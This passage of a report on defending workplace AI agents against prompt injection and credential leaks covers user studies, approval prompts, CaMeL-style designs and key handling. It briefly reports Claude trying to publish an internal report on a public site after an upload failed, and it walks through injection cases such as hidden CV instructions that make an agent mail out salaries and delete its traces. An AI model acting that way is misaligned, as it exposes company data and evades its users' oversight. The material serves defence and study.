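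The competitors could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action they had to trigger, so the overall success rate of 3% is weak evidence of how often real attacks succeed. An automated judge, not a person, decided whether an answer revealed the attack.

People also miss faults in AI output that they can inspect. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects, even though the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79% of the tasks where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

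Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them their first-round results. Practice may explain some of the gain. The effect of an obvious failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects in tasks that came right after one with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These were ordinary coding errors that a careful reader could find, whereas an injection may leave no sign in the answer.

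### Testing people with compromised agents

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has compromised their agent. They gave each of 303 participants three of nine tasks, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs. Every task included an attack, usually a prompt injection. The researchers encouraged participants to work naturally and asked only afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual. They counted "unsure" as noticing.

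| Warning in the software | How often participants noticed something |
|---|---|
| One disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder with every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task after suspicious output | 25.0% |

Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The percentages in the table appear to be shares of tasks, because 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack at some point. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than they look. The alerts depend on software that can recognise suspicious output. The study had no attack-free tasks, so it could not measure how often people would suspect a harmless answer.

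Participants who felt sure they could spot problems with AI did no better than the rest, noticing 8.0% of attacks compared with 8.9%. Technical professionals did slightly worse than other users with all three warnings. Some participants who missed an attack trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, which they took as evidence that the system was safe.

Li and colleagues recommend training people with simulated attacks. In the reminder and alert groups, over 90% of those who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future. But the researchers did not test them again, and phishing trials have shown that better attitudes don't reliably change behaviour.

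### Approval prompts

An approval prompt pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses an action. It can stop an injection that has already worked on the model, provided the user reads the request, understands it and is willing to refuse.

#### How often people approve

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless, so this figure does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but someone may reject a plan because they prefer another design.

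Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not why. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. Anthropic also had a reason to publish unflattering results about human review, because it was replacing most approval prompts with an automatic check by default on several plans. The check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so also asking people to approve every command would have added little.

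#### Habituation

People pay less attention to a request the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company had already called this problem "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Many users turn off the approval prompts, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

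*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. Over time, the reviewers approved more of the code and scrutinised it less. Some of the extra approvals may have been justified if the agents' code had improved.

Knowing about the risks does not seem to make people more careful. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who did not. Differences in how much they used agents did not explain the gap. The survey relies on self-reports and cannot show that awareness makes people careless, but it gives employers little reason to expect a talk about past incidents to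 change what staff approve.

#### What the request leaves out

Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A developer who approves running a script also approves everything inside it, but the prompt doesn't show the script's contents. A request to open a web page looks harmless even if the agent has added company data to the address.

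It may also be unclear where the data is going. A routine code upload can be a leak if the project is public rather than private. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automatic check blocked the attempt, but a busy employee might have mistaken it for a second try at the same upload.

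Developers seem least careful about the actions most likely to send data out. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 36% often let an agent access the internet, outside services or connected tools without close review, while 21% often let one read secrets or other sensitive files that way.

An attack can also use a tool that the user approved earlier. In *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised*, rawveg describes a 2025 demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs. A connector that offered a daily random fact later changed its own description to include instructions for the agent. The agent then sent the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker through a WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved.

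#### When approvals help

People do much better in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people with no professional software background as they supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, another relied on a model to review them, and a third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never".

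The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the improper actions, letting 148 of 245 through. The group that decided on every action blocked roughly 60%. That is far better than Anthropic's testers did, probably because there were few requests and the prompts described them in everyday terms. Participants also had frequent reason to refuse, since seven of the 18 actions were improper. Real injections are much rarer, and the improper actions in this study came from the agent overreaching, not from an attack.

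Standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants chose "ask" for most of their rules and then approved 133 of the 148 improper actions themselves.

Approvals still make sense when they are rare, specific and tied to actions nobody can undo. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends saving users' attention for decisions that need human judgement, and grouping related actions into one review. Salerno and colleagues want approval requests to show more clearly what an action will do and whether it can be undone. For example, an email assistant could search without asking, but stop before sending anything outside the company and show the user the recipient, the full text and any attachments. The user could then judge, without technical knowledge, whether they meant to send that message to that person. Anthropic still recommends that people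 review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What staff can control

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 601 British adults who used chatbots at work at least weekly. About 39% had given the chatbot content they had not created, 24% had connected it to another program, such as a calendar or email, and 12% had done both. In that last group, an outsider's instructions could reach connected data, though the survey did not ask whether people had done both in the same conversation. Connections are probably more common now that more assistants work as agents.

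Employees can reduce the risk in several ways, none of which requires them to recognise an attack:

- Connect only the accounts that the work needs, and disconnect them when it is finished.
- Give the assistant permission to read or draft, but not to send, if the tool offers that choice.
- Avoid "always allow" for anything that sends data, publishes it or runs commands. In June 2026, half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed practically any command.
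- Keep outsiders' documents and private company data in separate sessions. Opening a new chat is not enough if the mail account is still connected.
- Ask for something narrow, such as "summarise these emails and do not reply". The model may still follow an injection, but any reply it sends is then clearly wrong.

These choices remove one of the three conditions for data theft, or at least make an improper action easier to spot.

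#### Reporting odd behaviour

Staff should report a sent email they did not write, a search the task did not need, or an answer containing details from unrelated work. They should stop the session and note the time, but keep the conversation and the suspect document, because the security team needs both to find the cause.

If an attacker sends the same email to many employees, one employee's report can protect the others. Suppose 20 employees' assistants follow its instructions, and each employee independently has an 8.6% chance of noticing something, as in the study's disclaimer group. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.914^20, or about 83%. The chance that someone reports it is lower, because the study's participants mentioned their suspicions only when the researchers asked, and some were unsure.

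#### Who needs to know what

| Role | What they need to know | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Outside documents can contain invisible instructions, and a good answer does not rule out a leak | Which accounts to connect, which documents to combine and when to report |
| Developers | A short command can run a long script, and a saved approval covers later uses | Which commands and add-ons to allow, and which credentials the agent can reach |
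| Administrators | A tool that appears only to read may also send data, and some settings leave a route open | Which connectors staff may use, what the default permissions are and who checks the logs |

Ordinary users do not need to learn shell commands. Administrators need more detailed knowledge because the default settings they choose apply to everyone, including people who skipped the training.

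### A recruiter's assistant

Suppose a recruiter uses an assistant that reads applicants' CVs and can search and send company email. One applicant is an attacker who wants to know what the company pays.

| What happens | What the recruiter sees |
|---|---|
| The attacker applies for a job with a CV that contains hidden instructions. | An ordinary CV |
| The recruiter asks the assistant to compare 40 CVs with the job description. | A message that the assistant is reading documents |
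| The model follows the hidden instructions and searches the mailbox for salary offers. | Perhaps "Searching mail", which could be a search for letters from applicants |
| The assistant asks to send an email to the attacker. | A request to write to one of the applicants |
| The assistant finishes the comparison. | A sensible shortlist |

The approval request is the recruiter's best chance to stop the theft. If it shows only the recipient's address, the recruiter has little reason to refuse, because recruiters write to applicants all day and this person really has applied. A recruiter who sees the full message should notice the list of other people's salaries, but may miss it after approving 50 routine replies that day.

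Checking the mailbox later may not help either. In Li and colleagues' mail task, the attacker's email contained instructions for the agent to send out personal information and then delete both that email and the agent's reply. Even when an alert interrupted them, participants noticed something wrong in only 15% of these tasks.

The recruiter can prevent this theft by disconnecting company mail before giving the assistant the CVs. The hidden instructions can still reach the model, but it cannot search the mailbox or send email. If the assistant has another way to send data out, such as opening web pages, it could still leak details from the other 39 CVs, so an administrator should check for this. The recruiter can write to the successful applicants later, in a session that does not include the CVs.

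Even with email disconnected, an applicant can still use hidden instructions to get onto the shortlist. The recruiter can check for this by comparing the shortlisted CVs, and a few that the assistant rejected, with the job requirements. If a weak candidate is at the top for no visible reason, the recruiter should send the original file to the security team, because a printout would lose the hidden text.

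If the company has built mail access into the recruitment tool, the recruiter may be unable to turn it off. The administrator or developer who set up the tool then decides whether it keeps that access, and the recruiter can't make up for their decision by handling CVs carefully.

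## What do technical controls prevent that training cannot?

Technical controls can stop leaks that employees have no chance to notice, such as those caused by an injection hidden in a CV or a coding agent opening a settings file. Model training, attack detectors and prompt scanners make leaks less likely, while stricter designs can close at least one route completely. For example, an agent with no way to send anything outside the company cannot email a file to an attacker, even if the attacker has fooled the model.

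Even a small chance of theft per attempt adds up over many attempts. Suppose an injected instruction has a 1% chance of working, and a detector catches 95% of those that would have worked. Each attempt then has a 0.05% chance of success. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9995^1000, or about 39%, compared with more than 99.99% without the detector. That is a large improvement, but a company that could not tolerate a single theft would still face a serious risk.

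### Making the model harder to fool

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. In a method called SecAlign, the training examples keep the user's request and the outside text in separate parts of the prompt, and the model learns to prefer answers that act only on the request. Staff do not have to change how they work, but the employer relies on the model's developer to do the training.

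The protection can weaken on unfamiliar work. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports tests of Meta SecAlign, a model trained in this way. Attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and 9.0% of the time on a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

A detector is a separate program that reads incoming text before the agent does and estimates whether it contains an injected instruction. Some detectors are small, fast models trained on examples of attacks, while others use a full language model. Wang and colleagues also describe detectors that monitor the agent's own model for signs that outside text is drawing its attention away from the user's request. When a detector finds a suspicious passage, the software removes it or stops the task.

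Ma, Li and colleagues found in *AutoDojo* (2026) that attackers who revised their text after each failure got past many detectors and other defences that had stopped attacks with fixed text.

Detectors also raise false alarms. Business email is full of harmless instructions, such as a request to pay an invoice by Friday, and a detector may remove a sentence the employee's task depends on. In tests by Ma and colleagues, two detectors, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model.

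Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. He calls that rate "very much a failing grade" in web security because an attacker will look for the other 5%. His standard is right for a company targeted by a skilled attacker. Stopping most attempts is still useful against less determined attackers, and the security team can learn of attempted attacks from a detector's alerts.

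But a detector's mistakes can cluster, just as successful injections can. A detector with a 95% detection rate could stop 19 out of 20 mass emails completely and miss the other one in nearly every inbox.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and elsewhere, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce limits in the software around it. The paper discusses eleven real attacks on agents that could have been prevented with established security principles. The researchers still want developers to make models more robust, but consider this insufficient on its own.

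#### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. An agent that sorts customer support tickets could have its own account that can read only one ticket queue. An injection in a ticket then could not expose the payroll files, because the agent cannot open them.

Somebody has to work out what each task needs and update the permissions when the work changes. It is much quicker to let an assistant use everything the employee can open, which is how Rovo came to have access to so many tickets and documents. If the permissions are too tight, staff will ask for exceptions or use another tool.

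Least privilege also leaves the agent free to misuse the access it has. Wang and colleagues tested Progent, a program that enforces rules about which tools an agent may use and how. Progent stopped nearly all attacks that tried to switch the agent to a forbidden tool, but it did little against attacks that altered a detail of a permitted action. For example, an attack could change the account number for a payment, and the rules would not catch it because they allowed payments and the altered one looked like any other.

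#### Permitted destinations

An allow-list is a list of the destinations to which an agent may send data. Software outside the model checks the address of every web request, message and upload, and blocks any whose address is not on the list. The software does not have to detect the attack or interpret the data. If Rovo had been able to open only the websites the company used for its work, it could not have sent the stolen text to the attacker's server. The checks have to cover every way data can leave, including images and link previews.

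Restricting an agent to a list of approved systems suits agents with a fixed job. An agent that files expenses may need to contact only three systems, but one that researches new suppliers has to open websites nobody could have listed in advance. A company could instead let the research agent browse freely and keep private data away from it.

A permitted destination can also be too broad. Many companies would permit a site where programmers share code, but an attacker can read public projects there. The list should therefore name the company's own projects, not the whole site. Similarly, a list that allows every address at a large email provider would include the attacker's.

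### How CaMeL works

Some agents have to read outsiders' text and act on private data in the same task. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design for such agents. It separates the model that plans the work from the model that reads untrusted text, and tracks where each piece of data came from.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the design with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

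1. One model, the planner, receives the request. It knows what tools are available but does not see the email.
2. The planner writes a short program for the whole task.
3. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
4. A second model, the reader, looks for Bob's address in the email. The reader has no tools, and the software accepts only an answer in the form of an email address. It labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
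5. Before sending the reminder, the software checks the address against the security rules. It sends the message if the rules trust that address, and otherwise can ask the user for approval.

In simplified form, the program might look like this:

```
email = get_latest_email()
address = reader("Find Bob's address", email)
send(to=address, text="Our meeting is tomorrow.")
```

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an attacker. The planner never reads that instruction, and the reader sees it only after the program is written. No line in the program forwards anything, and the reader cannot add one.

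In April 2023, Willison proposed separating a planner from a reader. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could still get the reader to return the wrong address, so that a message meant for Bob went to the attacker. This matters more when the message contains a confidential document than when it is a reminder. CaMeL deals with this weakness through the labels and the check in step 5.

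Willison notes a possible privacy benefit. The planner never receives the contents of emails or files, so a company could use a powerful model from an outside provider as the planner and run a smaller model on its own computers as the reader.

### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe CaMeL's loss of usefulness on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. Other groups have found much larger losses. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, ran several defences on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini:

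| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.66% | 63.54% |
| PIGuard (a detector) | 0.85% | 43.33% |
| Progent (permission rules) | 7.17% | 63.42% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.97% |
| AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did without protection. *SecureClaw* (2026) gives almost the same result. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 29 of the 97 tasks. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of their five models.

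All three papers come from designers of rival defences, who may not have set up CaMeL as well as its inventors would. On the other side, Ilia Shumailov co-wrote both the CaMeL paper and the one that calls its cost modest.

The choice of model probably explains part of the disagreement. CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program before seeing any of the data, which is hard for a small, older model such as GPT-4o-mini. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an extended version of CaMeL on five models and found that the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest. An employer using a current model might therefore lose much less than the table suggests.

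The security rules also make AI tools less useful. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching on CaMeL's rules halves its usefulness on banking tasks. *SPA* (2026) describes a different system with similar checks. Only four attacks succeeded before the researchers switched the checks on, and none of 949 did afterwards, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%.

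The checks often block what the user wanted. If an employee asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number has to come from that file. The software can detect that the number came from an untrusted document, but not whether the supplier or an attacker wrote it, so it must refuse the payment or ask somebody.

CaMeL also requires more computation. On the median AgentDojo task, it used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as an unprotected agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Providers generally charge by the amount of text, so the bill would rise by a similar factor.

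Someone must also write the rules and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this and warn about approval fatigue. But tracking the source of data can reduce the number of approval requests, because actions that involve only trusted data don't need approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that tracked data this way needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human approvals than a basic agent, while completing as many tasks.

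### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL prevents outside text from adding steps to the program, but the text can still be false. If a supplier's email gives the wrong delivery date, the model that reads it will return the wrong date. An attacker can use the same weakness to influence any choice the program makes based on that model's output.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, studied this problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner wrote a long program in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. An attacker could not add an action, but could mislead the model reading the screen and so send the agent down the wrong branch, for instance to a malicious website. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

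Protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarising some job applicants. One agent read the applicants' details from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction. A coordinating agent summarised the details and included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

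They fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. On their benchmark for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and 0% with the fix. A company that connects agents from several suppliers should ask how the agents pass labels to each other, since each supplier may have tested only its own agent.

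Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can lose track of a secret when the program's next step depends on it, for example on whether a bank balance is above a certain amount. They built an alternative with a computer-checked proof that its tracking works. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its rules switched off.

#### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

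Separating planning from reading works badly when an agent's next steps are supposed to come from outside text. An employee might ask an agent to install a program by following its setup guide, or to do everything on a to-do list. The planner cannot write the steps without reading the document. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed could not support such tasks.

Tasks in which the content an agent reads determines its action are the easiest to attack. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the content determined the action, compared with 43–64% when the user had named the action. For tasks that depend on content in this way, an employer may have to fall back on giving the agent only the access it needs and restricting where it can send data, and accept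 that it may do the wrong thing within those limits.

AgentSys, designed by Wen and colleagues, is less strict than CaMeL. Separate worker agents read the outside text, and each returns only a few fields that the main agent specified in advance, such as a date and a price. The main agent can then decide what to do next. This separation also stops an injected instruction from staying in the main agent's context for the rest of the task. AgentSys did not reduce the agent's usefulness in their test, but it relies partly on a language model to judge whether some actions are acceptable, and a few attacks still succeeded.

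### The Framing Gap experiment

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) compared several of these controls against the same kind of theft. They gave an agent a fake secret, told it not to reveal the secret or send it anywhere except one trusted website, and then asked it to summarise a web page that contained an injected instruction. They counted a theft only if the agent leaked the secret after reading that page but not after reading a clean one.

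GPT-4o never leaked the secret in 200 obvious attacks. When the page presented sending the secret as a routine technical step, GPT-4o leaked it in 40% of 160 attempts. A company that tested only the obvious attacks would have thought the agent was safe.

Rahman and Kim then tried different protections against the reworded attacks. They tested the written instructions on GPT-4o and the other protections on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

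| Model | Protection | Attempts that leaked the secret |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No confidentiality instruction | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o | An ordinary confidentiality instruction | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o | A list of forbidden actions, plus the words "in any form" | 0% |
| GPT-4o | A similar list without "in any form" | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Outside text in its own part of the prompt | 38.8% |
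| Llama 3.1 8B | SecAlign training | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Permitted destinations only | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Separate planner and reader | 0% |

An ordinary instruction to keep the secret made little or no difference. One wording worked perfectly, but it failed when the researchers removed a three-word phrase. An employer should therefore not rely on a sentence in the system prompt to protect a password, even if that sentence has passed a test.

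SecAlign did not help either when Rahman and Kim used it in an agent with tools. SecAlign trains models to handle text, and it did work against the kind of attack it was designed for. A standard injection that succeeded every time against the untrained model failed in all 20 attempts against the trained one. The differences between the three weak results for Llama may be due to chance, since identical runs in their experiments could differ by about 13 percentage points.

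The list of permitted destinations prevented every theft by definition, because a theft meant sending the secret to any website other than the trusted one, and the list blocked exactly those requests. The result confirms that this control does not depend on the attacker's wording, but it cannot show how often a real company could manage with such a short list.

The zero rate for the planner and reader is also mostly due to the design, because the planner, which held the secret, never saw the page, and the reader never had the secret. The agent still produced an acceptable summary of nine out of ten clean pages, although this was a favourable test because nothing on the page affected the plan. Rahman and Kim also mention one slip by the planner in 100 runs, so the true rate may be slightly above zero.

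The researchers also tested a filter that searched outgoing data for the secret. It blocked the secret in its original form but often missed it when the model had altered it before sending. An improved filter could undo the alterations the researchers had anticipated, but it missed one they had held back for the test. Many companies already scan outgoing traffic for confidential data in a similar way and should expect the same weakness against a deliberate attack.

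The experiment used older models, and each agent made only one decision, so the percentages do not apply to current products. When Rahman and Kim tried some of the pages on ChatGPT itself, it resisted all 48 valid attempts, but they could not tell which of its protections was responsible.

### Scanning prompts for credentials

A prompt scanner looks for credentials in a prompt before it leaves the employee's device. It might run as a browser add-on or as part of a coding agent. It searches for the fixed characters that many services put at the start of their keys, and for long random strings near words such as "password". If it finds one, it blocks the prompt, warns the employee, or replaces the credential with a placeholder. Replacement is the least disruptive because the employee still gets an answer.

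Training does little to prevent an employee from pasting 300 lines of a log without reading them, but a scanner can help when this happens. For a coding agent, the scanner must also check the files and command output that the agent adds to its context.

Scanners make leaks less likely but do not rule them out. They can miss a password that appears in a screenshot or is made of ordinary words, and they cannot check prompts that an employee sends from a personal phone.

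Making a scanner more sensitive produces more false alarms. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues searched ChatGPT conversations, only about one match in 12 was real. Staff who saw 11 false warnings for every real one would soon stop reading them.

Employers should also ask where the scanning happens. If the scanner sends every prompt to its maker's servers, another company receives any credentials they contain.

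#### What blocking did for public code

GitHub has used a similar control on public code for several years. Since 29 February 2024, it has by default blocked developers from publishing code that contains a credential it recognises, though they can override the block.

Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a search of 224 million public GitHub projects, using a snapshot with data up to 7 August 2025. In late July 2026, the company tried the credentials it had found, and 543,699 still worked. Half had been public for at least 784 days. The oldest was an AWS key in a file last changed in November 2009.

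According to Truffle Security, the block roughly halved the rate at which the kinds of credential it recognises reached public code. But 51.8% of the working credentials were of kinds that GitHub does not block by default. The three largest groups show the difference:

| Kind of credential | Number still working | Blocked by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud service accounts | 69,041 | Yes |
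| MongoDB database addresses containing a login | 51,067 | No |
| Google API keys | 33,343 | No |

GitHub deliberately excludes Google API keys from the secrets it blocks. Some of these keys belong in public web pages, for example to display a map, while others let the holder run up charges for using an AI model. The two kinds look identical, so blocking one would mean blocking the other. Scanning prompts involves the same tradeoff between missing real secrets and interrupting people over harmless ones.

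The 784-day figure covers only leaked keys that still worked when Truffle Security tested them. It leaves out keys that their owners had cancelled, so it doesn't measure how long a leaked key usually stays active. Every key in the count had also been public for at least 354 days, because the snapshot ended that long before the tests. The figure shows that a very large number of owners never cancel a leaked key, but not what share of owners do this.

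Truffle Security sells software that finds secrets, so it would benefit if readers thought GitHub's block was inadequate. But it tested every credential it counted, as it did in its Hugging Face study.

### Vaults and brokers

A vault is a protected store that releases credentials only to approved people and programs. Moving keys from settings files into a vault keeps a coding agent from coming across them while exploring a project. But if the agent itself fetches a key from the vault, the key enters its context just as if the agent had read it in a settings file.

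A broker solves this by using the key on the agent's behalf. For example, an agent might need to look up failed payments:

1. An administrator stores the payment service's key in the vault.
2. The agent sends the broker a request for the list of failed payments. The request contains no key.
3. The broker checks that this agent may make this kind of request.
4. The broker adds the key and passes the request to the payment service.
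5. The service returns the list, and the broker gives it to the agent without the key.

When a company handles a key through a credential broker, the key never enters the prompt. It therefore cannot end up in the chat history, at the model's provider or in training data, and a prompt injection cannot extract it from the context. This protection does not depend on staff remembering a rule.

A misled agent can still use the broker. If the key allows refunds and the broker passes on every request, an injection could make the agent send refunds to an attacker, even though the agent never sees the key. The broker therefore needs its own rules, such as allowing this agent to list payments but not to issue refunds. The agent should also have no way to reach the vault except through the broker.

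Setting up a broker takes work for every service, and some older programs can read a password only from a file. The broker also becomes an attractive target, since anyone who takes it over can use all the keys it manages. Employees who know a password can still paste it into a chatbot.

### Short-lived and narrow keys

A short-lived key stops working after a set time, perhaps an hour. It can still leak, but a thief who finds it in an old chat or a public file after it expires cannot use it. A key that expired after 90 days could not have appeared in Truffle Security's count, because every key there was at least 354 days old.

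Key expiry is less effective against thieves who act within hours, as some did in the Dragos experiment. A one-hour limit would have stopped many of those attempts, but not one would have been stopped by a 30-day limit.

A narrow key allows only a few actions. It might read only one table in a database, or work only from the company's own servers. If a developer pastes a key that can only read product descriptions, the company still has to cancel it, but there is much less to investigate.

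Programs need a way to renew short-lived keys automatically, and a fault in the renewal system can stop several services at once. A program must also prove its identity to get a new key. If it does this with a permanent password, that password can leak just as a permanent key could. Keys with narrow permissions take more planning, and a company may have to keep track of hundreds of them.

### Canary tokens

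A canary token can alert a company to a leak but does not prevent one. For example, an administrator could put a fake database password in a settings file or a shared document and set an alarm to go off if somebody tries it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the password, so any alarm is worth investigating. If each location has a different token, the alarm also shows which copy leaked.

Canary tokens, such as fake passwords, cost little and can reveal thefts that staff and scanners have missed, but only if the thief tries to use them. They can also raise false alarms. A coding agent that finds a fake password may try it while working on a legitimate task, though the administrator at least learns that the agent is reading the file.

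### What to do after a leak

Rotating a leaked credential works no matter how it leaked. Some companies also rotate credentials on a schedule, which limits how long an unnoticed leak can do harm. When companies delay rotation, it is usually because a forgotten program may stop working when the old credential does.

After a leak, a sensible order is:

1. Report it, and keep the chat for now.
2. Decide whether to disable the credential at once. For an administrator's password or a key to customer records, this is usually worth an interruption to the service. For a less powerful key, the owner can take a few minutes to prepare the replacement first.
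3. Create a new credential and give it to the programs that need it.
4. Cancel the old credential, if it still works, and test that it has stopped. On many services, creating a new key leaves the old one active.
5. End any sessions that began with the old credential, and look for new users or keys that a thief may have added.
6. Check the service's records for any use between the leak and the cancellation. If a stranger has used the credential, the company has a break-in to investigate and may have a legal duty to report it.
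7. Look for other credentials in the same text. A settings file often contains several.
8. Delete the chat, along with any shared link, saved memory or document that contains the credential.
9. Fix the cause, for instance by moving the credential behind a broker.

If the credential leaked through a prompt injection, the company should disconnect the agent before step 3. Otherwise the agent might read the new credential and send that out too.

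The owner should not assume that someone else will cancel the key. GitHub passes some of the credentials it finds in public code to the companies that issued them but, according to Truffle Security, doesn't require those companies to cancel them. If someone pastes a key into a private chat, the company that issued it may get no such warning.

#### Why deleting the chat is not enough

Deleting a chat removes the copy the employee can see but may leave copies in other systems the prompt passed through. A thief who copied the prompt on its way to the model still has it. The service that issued the pasted key will also keep accepting it, because deleting the chat doesn't revoke the key.

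Deleting the chat too early can make things worse, because the employee may not remember which of three keys was in the log. The security team then has to rotate all three or guess.

Once the owner cancels the key, every copy of it is useless, including those nobody knows about. The same chat log may also contain customers' names or details of the company's systems, which nobody can cancel. Deleting the chat is still worthwhile for that information because it leaves less for a later intruder or prompt injection to find.
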